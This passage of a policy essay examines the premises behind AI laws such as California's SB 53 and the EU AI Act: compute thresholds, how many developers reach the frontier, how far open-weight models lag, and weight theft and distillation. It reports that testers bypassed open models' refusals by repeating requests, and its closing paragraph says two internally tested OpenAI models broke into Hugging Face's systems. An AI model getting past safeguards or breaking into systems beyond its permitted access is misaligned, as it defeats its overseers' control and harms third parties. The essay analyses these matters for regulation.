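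Its advice on counting is almost the opposite of that paper's. It recommends counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights, with exclusions only under clear criteria. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. Pre-training alone is below the European threshold, but the total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above it. The study says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models became common, which shows how quickly a counting rule can go out of date.

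A regulator can check a declared total by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size and data, and a large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. Neither estimate can reveal a training run that the developer never declared, so the study also considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. It proposes that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, instead of waiting until the total passes the threshold.

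Erben and colleagues recommend updating the threshold through regular reviews and advice from expert groups. They do not think a threshold can follow a fixed level of capability for long, and would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they favour raising the European threshold to 10^26, and notes that the AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them. Anthropic now wants American lawmakers to lower their threshold from that same figure, because it worries about missing some of the leading models that the European experts wanted to concentrate on.

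The experts wrote before Anthropic's disclosure, and the 20 models with the highest compute totals may no longer be the 20 most capable. Reviewers who adjust the threshold until it covers 20 models could therefore leave out an efficient company's best models and still appear to have met their target. They would need to identify the 20 most capable models first, then check how many the threshold covers.

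### A premise record for the 10^26 threshold

The two assumptions behind California's threshold need separate entries because different evidence would refute each one. The deadlines and the choice of a panel are illustrative.

| Field | Compute and capability | Capability and danger |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Every model that advanced the frontier in 2026 took more than 10^26 operations to train | No model that took 10^26 operations or fewer can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon |
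| Provision | SB 53's definition of "frontier model" | The same definition, read with that of "catastrophic risk" |
| Origin | Inferred from section 22757.14 | Inferred from the two definitions |
| If false | The law leaves out models at the frontier | Some developers of dangerous models have no duties |
| How it could fail | Better algorithms or more reinforcement learning, by the end of 2026 | Distillation, reuse of open weights or better algorithms, by the end of 2028 |
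| Indicator | Compute total of each model that sets a new high on a named index | Expert tests of the ten strongest models at or below the threshold |
| Failure point | One model at or below the threshold | One model that passes the test and a repeat by a second team |
| Evidence | Developers' totals, which they can withhold | Tests by government institutes and developers, which they may not publish |
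| Checker | Independent panel, twice a year | Nobody yet |
| Result | Failed, December 4, 2026, on Anthropic's statement; the panel should ask for the models' names and totals | Unknown |
| Response | The Department of Technology proposes a new definition within 90 days | The Department asks the legislature within 90 days to assign and fund the tests |

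## The premise that few developers reach the frontier

A law that defines dangerous models correctly can still fail if too many companies build them. Lawmakers wrote the American rules with a handful of developers in mind, and several parts of the design depend on that number staying small.

The premise matters for supervision. If ten large developers each filed a quarterly summary of internal-use risks, California would receive 40 documents a year, which a small office can read. A hundred developers would send 400. The premise also matters for affordability, because lawmakers reserved the heavier duties for companies that they thought could pay for them.

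Voluntary agreements depend even more on there being few developers at the frontier. Kaplan describes a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories adopt common limits on their models, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Three companies might keep such a promise to one another, but if a fourth that has promised nothing is five months behind, they can wait only about five months before it catches up.

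### Three different counts

"Few companies are at the frontier" can mean that few models exceed a fixed compute threshold, that few developers have trained such models, or that few developers are within a set distance of the best model. One of these counts can rise while another falls.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, the newest from mid-2025. They come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

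The third count is based on capability. On August 13, 2026, the best released model in Epoch AI's capability index was Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points. Eight developers had a model within eight points of that score: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The compute list includes Inflection and Saudi Aramco, which are far from the frontier, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold and about a tenth of the American one.

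The third count also depends heavily on the distance chosen. Two developers were within five points of the best model, and four were within six. A year earlier, the same index had three developers within five points and five within eight. So the group at the top had shrunk slightly, and the group just behind it had grown.

### Forecasting the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of the first count. It estimates how much compute the world will use for training, then divides that total among models of different sizes.

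1. They project the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times the weight of the second, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
2. They assume that 40 percent of this compute trains released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They draw the largest model's share of that training compute at random from a range of roughly 5 to 50 percent.
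4. They divide the rest by a pattern in the data for 2017 to 2023. If the largest run takes M operations, the share of training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is (m/M)^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 percent.
5. They generate random models of each size until the compute runs out, and count those above each threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times.

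Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a middle forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. The forecast starts from the cost of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. The range covers scenarios from stalled investment to an investment boom.

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
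|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | Over 200 (60–500) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the predicted range. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they had fitted it to data from the same years.

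The published counts are too old to show whether few developers reach the frontier. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, which is consistent with a rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. The mid-2025 total may be higher, because Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. The named candidates for 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. All three estimates date from 2025, and Epoch AI labels those for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 speculative.

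Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that both forecasts for that threshold are too high. The company had ample computing power, having spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It evidently used most of that for purposes such as experiments and serving customers rather than for very large training runs. If other developers do the same, the 40 percent in Kumar and Manning's second step is too high.

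The forecasts could also understate regulators' workload. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so one model in the forecast could require several reports.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

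Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. About 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of that run, and the number hardly changes between 2025 and 2028. Over the same period, the number of new models above 10^25 rises from about 22 a year to 48.

The reason follows from their fourth step. Let s be the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and c the threshold. When k is 1, the expected number of new models above the threshold is

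N = (1/s) × ln(M/c)

If c is always a tenth of M, then M/c is always 10. With s at about 0.16, the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, N is between 14 and 15 every year. If c is fixed and M grows about fourfold a year, the number of new models rises by roughly nine each year.

A steady count is convenient for a regulator, but one company can move a relative threshold for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run before 2025 was Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. The new threshold would have excluded any later model trained with as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an estimated 3.4 × 10^25), even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher than Grok 3 on the index. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run,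 which its owner may keep secret.

The Center for Data Innovation prefers a moving definition based on capability, and points out that the AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. That removes the Grok 3 problem, but any threshold that moves with the frontier can end up excluding models as dangerous as those it once covered.

### Measuring follower lag

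A count describes one moment. To find out how long a small group stays small, a regulator can measure follower lag:

L_n(x) = t_n(x) − t_1(x)

Here t_n(x) is the date on which the nth developer released a model scoring at least x. OpenAI reached 150 points with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Google followed on November 18, Anthropic on February 5, 2026, and xAI on February 17. L_4(150) is therefore 194 days, the time between OpenAI's release and xAI's. The table gives the same calculation for six levels, using Epoch AI's scores up to August 13, 2026. OpenAI was first at every level.

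| Level | First reached | L_2 (days) | L_3 (days) | L_4 (days) | First Chinese developer (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | March 2023 | 352, Anthropic | 427, Google | 497, Meta | 555, Alibaba |
| 140 | December 2024 | 69, Anthropic | 104, Google | 162, DeepSeek | 162, DeepSeek |
| 145 | April 2025 | 50, Google | 84, xAI | 166, Anthropic | 204, Moonshot |
| 150 | August 2025 | 103, Google | 182, Anthropic | 194, xAI | 243, Z.ai |
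| 154 | December 2025 | 56, Anthropic | 70, Google | 210, Meta | 217, Moonshot |
| 157 | March 2026 | 84, Anthropic | 133, Moonshot | 161, Google | 133, Moonshot |

Lags shrank a great deal after GPT-4 and have shown no clear trend since. The fourth developer to match GPT-4 took 16 months, while the fourth to reach each later level in the table took between five and seven. The lag in the last row may be shorter only because the data end 161 days after OpenAI reached that level, so a longer lag could not have been recorded. Lags at recent levels are always biased downward in this way, because slower developers have had less time to catch up.

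The measured lag also depends on the level chosen. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, which makes DeepSeek the second developer to reach 139, 34 days after OpenAI, but the fourth to reach 140, with a lag of 162 days. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that lags measured from release dates will be too long or too short, because developers release models in jumps, and recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead. Chinese developers don't appear to be catching up steadily on that measure either. Epoch AI's trend for the best reasoning models passed R1's score 67 days before R1 appeared, the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 about seven months before its release in April 2026, and the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 about five months before its release in July.

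Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reports "near parity" between the top American and Chinese models, with a performance gap of 2.7 percent. A regulator can't tell from that percentage how long the gap would take to close.

Two biases make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which include most of the Chinese companies, tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. The leaders also have unreleased models, and t_1 is measured only from a model's release.

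### What speeds followers up and what slows them down

Developers behind the frontier know that what the leaders have done can be done, and often roughly how. DeepSeek published how it trained R1, so other companies could copy the method. Better methods also reduce the compute needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5's score about eight months after GPT-5, with perhaps a seventh of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

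backslashN thinks this undermines Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI. The plan would let researchers publish algorithmic progress, on the reasoning that governments would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use it. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, many more clusters are large enough.

Followers can also distil the leaders' models and hire their staff. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. In July 2026 the company released a model that scored just above 150, less than a year after GPT-5 reached that level.

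Chips and money are available outside the leading group. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. But it thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years.

The factors that slow other developers are mostly the reverse of those that help them. Laboratories keep their best methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The cost of staying near the frontier has also risen steeply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, which would last about four days at its late-2026 rate. Chinese companies also have less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

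These forces may explain why so few developers are within five points of the best model and so many are within eight. A company can get most of the way cheaply by copying, but the last few points seem to require original research and a great deal of compute. If so, the premise that few developers are involved will hold for some time yet for rules that concern only the very best models, but not for rules about any capability that the leaders had seven months ago.

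### Companies that build on other companies' models

Most companies that use AI never train a model from scratch. Some fine-tune an open-weight model, and whether California's SB 53 covers them depends on whether the compute used by the model's original developer counts toward the law's threshold.

The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, reads the law as counting cumulative compute, so a company that fine-tunes a model must include the compute from the original training run. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, agrees that the text seems to require this but sees problems with counting compute either way. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and cumulative counting might make it a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service. If only a company's own compute counted, firms such as Cursor, which makes coding software,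 and Harvey, which serves lawyers, could fine-tune a model near the frontier with little oversight.

The two readings probably cover almost the same companies at present, because the open-weight models with published estimates are far below the threshold. A company that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have to add about 9 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26, and hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale.

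The difference between the two readings would appear suddenly if someone published the weights of a model above the threshold. Suppose the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and 400 companies then fine-tuned it, 30 of them with more than $500 million in revenue. California would gain 401 frontier developers under the cumulative reading, including the original one, but only one under the other reading. At least 30 of the 401 would owe the full set of duties. Forecasts of training runs would not have predicted the 400, because Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions, and Kumar and Manning follow its practice.

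Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. That seems sensible, though "substantial" would need a numerical definition. He would also consider adding a teacher model's compute to that of a student distilled from it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model instead becomes responsible as its provider, generally, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, and few if any of the 400 would reach it. Both this test and the cumulative count require the original developer's total, which Curl notes Alibaba hasn't disclosed for Qwen.

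### Revenue as a second filter

SB 53 applies the $500 million revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute test. The revenue test can only remove companies from the heavier tier, so its usefulness depends on whether it removes the right ones.

It does spare small firms the paperwork. In the fine-tuning example, it would exempt up to 370 of the 400 companies. But the remaining 30 would be the largest businesses, companies like Airbnb, and a company's size is weak evidence of whether its AI work is dangerous.

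The California test would have led to the opposite mistake in 2024. In February of that year, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which narrowly overtook GPT-4 at the top of the index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, Anthropic would have been exempt from the heavier duties for another year, whatever compute threshold the law had used.

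A spending test would have covered Anthropic in 2023. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes one such test, Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Anthropic's compute bill for 2023 was more than four times the $100 million threshold. A spending test gives earlier warning than a revenue test because developers spend money before a model becomes capable and usually earn revenue from it afterward. But a spending test is easier to dodge if a company can label training costs as something else, and its thresholds would need regular increases as budgets grow.

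Like any fixed threshold, the $500 million revenue line will cover more companies as the industry grows, whether or not any of them has moved closer to the frontier. A company with $50 million in revenue that triples its sales every year would cross it in just over two years.

### A premise record for the number of developers

The record below separates the size of the group from the time others take to join it. The limit for size is five developers, which is one reading of "handful", the word the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor used. The limit for time is 365 days because California reviews its definitions once a year, and the group can change substantially between reviews if others join faster than that. Both limits, like the deadlines, are illustrative.

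| Field | Size of the group | Speed of followers |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | At most five developers have released a model within eight points of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The fourth developer reaches a new capability level at least 365 days after the first |
| Provision | SB 53's definition of "large frontier developer" | SB 53's yearly review of definitions |
| Origin | Inferred from the revenue line and the legislature's findings | Inferred from the review interval |
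| If false | The heavier duties may miss capable developers, or reach more than the state can supervise | A yearly review finds new developers too late |
| How it could fail | Published methods, distillation, new capital, by the end of 2028 | The same causes, over the same period |
| Indicator | Number of developers within eight points, on a named version of the index | L_4 at each level that four developers have reached |
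| Failure point | Six or more developers at two checks in a row | L_4 below 365 days at two levels in a row |
| Evidence | Public scores, which omit unreleased models and which developers can inflate by tuning to benchmarks | The same scores, with release dates |
| Checker | Independent panel, twice a year | Independent panel, twice a year |
| Result | Eight on August 13, 2026; failed if the next check also finds six or more | Failed: between 161 and 210 days at all five levels first reached since December 2024 |
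| Response | The Department of Technology advises the legislature within 90 days on which companies to cover | The Department moves to a review every six months |

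## The premise that weights stay under the developer's control

Many of the AI companies just behind the leaders publish their models' weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models this way. Anyone who downloads such a model has the same full copy as its developer, but AI law still places the duties on the developer.

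### What a developer can do only while it holds the weights

When people use a model on the developer's servers, every request passes through equipment that the developer controls. Several common duties depend on this.

| Duty | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer has published them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | It can screen every request and ban users | It sees only the use on its own servers |
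| Correct a fault | It replaces the model for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, but old copies keep running |
| Withdraw the model | It ends access | It can only take down its own download page |
| Report incidents | It finds some in its own logs | It has to hear about them from someone else |

Duties that apply before release don't depend in the same way on the developer keeping control of the weights. A developer can test an open-weight model before releasing it, and California's transparency report is due whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights. Only part of each law therefore relies on the premise. In Europe, that part includes the Commission's power under Article 93 of the AI Act to make a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights were already public, such an order could stop official downloads but would not remove copies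 that people had already downloaded.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single disk and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. If a developer shares the weights with a limited group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy. Even a developer that wants to destroy its own model can't prove that it has, because training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

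Safeguards built into the weights are a poor substitute for control of the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

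In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open models is consistent with their findings.

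### How far behind the open models are

An open model matters less to a rule about the frontier if it is years behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

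Writing for Epoch AI, Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Some other estimates are higher than these, and some are lower. The May and September figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject.

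| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Best open model, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Best American open model (Amazon's Ergo), general index | 177 days |
| Barry | October 16, 2026 | Best open model, cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 23, 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
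| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 29, 2026 | Average since January, general index | 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different abilities. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general capability, though the two estimates are almost five months apart. AISI's two figures both concern GLM-5.2, which did better on separate skills than on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

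Timing accounts for more of it. Barry's estimate came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights did, so it describes an older open model. It also seems to count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for at least a month. AISI's method counts from the model's release, which would make the lag at least a month shorter.

Public tests probably also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lag by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private. This fits the suspicion that some developers tune their models to well-known tests.

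Like follower lag, all these figures leave out unreleased models. For a law about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity figure is more relevant, even though it is based on fewer tests. A regulator should record the lag both at release and on the day of the check, because the law's drafters could otherwise pick whichever suits them.

### What the lag gives a regulator

If open models are L months behind closed ones, a rule that binds only the developers of closed models has about L months before people can get a similar capability from an open model. If the rule needs r months to take effect, it is useful for L − r months. For example, with a lag of six months, a safety measure that takes two months to put in place is useful for four. If r is longer than L, the rule takes effect too late to be useful.

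Anthropic used such a period in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider strong at the same work. GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so the defenders' lead was at least five months.

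The lag behind the frontier is longer for people without specialized hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. But open-weight models can be much cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

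The measured lag of open models behind closed ones is a poor guide to the future lag. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had since narrowed, but it says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. The lag would also fall to zero if a leading company published the weights of its best model.

### Theft and leaks

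Theft could cut it further, because someone who steals an unreleased model gains a capability that no public index has recorded.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five levels of security. According to the report, AI companies could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Because weights are large files, developers can make them slower to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. At a limit of ten gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take 100 days to copy, and the developer might notice the theft in that time. But a thief who could compress the weights tenfold would need only ten days, and *Aggressive compression enables LLM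 weight theft*, a 2026 paper that Barnett cites, argues that such compression is a real danger.

The best-documented losses of model weights involved people who had permission to hold them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks a copy was circulating online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither case involved a hostile state obtaining a frontier model.

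A shortage of later cases would be weak evidence that thefts are rare. Thieves have reason to keep quiet, a company may not know that its weights were stolen, and California's reporting duty does not cover thefts that injure no one. Even the FRONTIER Act's broader duty would reveal only thefts that the developer discovers.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation gets around weight security because it trains a new model on the original model's answers, without needing its weights. A developer can meet every security duty and keep the weights on its own servers, and someone else can still copy some of the model's capabilities. The copy may not have the original's safeguards.

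In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure the volume of copying, not how much it improved the copiers' models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes further industrial-scale attempts that Anthropic reported in October. Anthropic's new defences include stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

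Zhou also reports that, as of October, the US government had not put the makers of Chinese open models on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The executive branch had also not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. This may matter less for monitoring than it seems, since successful distillation should show up as a shorter lag, whoever did it.

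### How rules have treated open models

The EU AI Act gives some open-source developers lighter duties. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. The reasoning is that publication already provides much of the same transparency. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must meet the full set of duties, including incident reports and continuing risk reduction, whether or not they can still carry them out.

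This leaves the compute threshold to determine which models keep the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of 2026's strongest open models, probably falls just below the threshold, so it may keep the exemption unless the Commission designates it.

America's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was based on the premise that weights stay under the developer's control. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, mainly to control exports of AI chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted companies based in the United States and some allied countries under certain conditions. The licence requirement did not cover published weights. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one, because there was no point in restricting them when anyone could download a better model.

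If the rule had been in force on December 3, 2026, with power judged by Raschka's index, it would have controlled only closed models that scored above 337, all of them released since the start of September. The limit would have risen with every better open model, without anyone amending the rule. But a single index can hide a gap in a dangerous skill, so an open model with a high general score could have exempted from control a closed model that was far better at cyberattacks. A rival state could also have loosened the American rule by arranging for one of its companies to publish a stronger open model.

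This approach was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Its reasons, the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, were unrelated to developments in open models. The same idea survives in the EU AI Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download.

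Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

### A proposal to monitor first

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, proposed something very close to monitoring this premise. President Biden had asked it, in an executive order, whether the government should restrict open weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to permanently rule them out. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and restrict access or take other steps if the evidence warranted it. It focused on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models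 and existing technology already allow.

The proposal soon lost political support. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. No agency appears to have adopted the NTIA's steps as a programme.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is in the same department as the NTIA, already produces some of this evidence by testing leading open models against closed ones. In July 2026, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI later rated Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, and in September it examined GLM-5.3. Under the NTIA's plan, results like these would have been compared with a threshold, and someone would have had to decide what to do when a model crossed it.

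The White House took a different approach in August 2026, when it planned a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The plan exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, adds that exempt models might face review later if they achieve a breakthrough. That order seems backwards, because developers can fix or withdraw a closed model that fails a test after release, but testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before the weights are public.

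### The dispute over open release

Open models have large benefits, many of which come from the same lack of developer control. Users can run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI says some safety research, including its own, needs access to weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal.

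The argument about security is harder to settle. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also includes a critic, Papadatos, who finds Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

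Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, infers that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, although some commentators had said that the model would be a disaster in the wrong hands. He bases this on GLM-5.3, which he judges to have crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept to this view, but said that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert.

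His evidence counts against predictions of immediate collapse. It is weaker evidence about what an open release in April would have done, because defenders spent the months in between repairing software with the closed model's help. A quiet September could mean that open release is fairly safe, or that the delay gave defenders enough time. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal must still get people to visit a malicious website.

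None of this can be carried over to biological weapons, where a society can't send out a repair overnight.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because most of the capable open models are Chinese and people will use them regardless. This modest shaping action can't keep weights under control, but it could influence which uncontrolled models people choose.

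### A premise record for control of the weights

Release and theft need separate entries because release is public and theft is secret. Distillation belongs under release, where its effects would appear as a shorter lag. The 365-day limit again matches California's yearly review, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Field | Release | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The best open-weight model is at least 365 days behind the best closed one, both in general capability and in cybersecurity | In the past 12 months, nobody has copied a closed frontier model's weights without permission |
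| Provision | SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents | SB 53's duty to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| Origin | Inferred from the placing of duties on developers | Inferred from the same provision |
| If false | People can use last year's frontier capability where no developer can see or stop them | An unknown holder has the model without the developer's safeguards |
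| How it could fail | Publication by a company near the frontier, or distillation, by the end of 2028 | Intrusion, a dishonest employee or a careless partner, by the end of 2028 |
| Indicator | Days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score, on two named indices | Number of confirmed cases of unauthorized copying |
| Failure point | Fewer than 365 days on either index | One case |
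| Evidence | Public scores, which developers can inflate by tuning to benchmarks | Developers' reports, which California requires only after death or injury |
| Checker | Independent panel, twice a year and after each major open release | Nobody yet |
| Result | Failed: 93 days in general capability on December 3, 2026; six to seven months in cybersecurity on October 16, 2026 | Unknown |
| Response | The Department of Technology advises the legislature within 90 days on which duties developers must complete before release | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours, and the Office decides within a week whom to warn |

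## The premise that serious harm comes only after release

A developer that keeps its weights secure can still lose control of what its model does. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in. This gap comes from the assumption, which nobody was monitoring, that a model does serious harm only after release.

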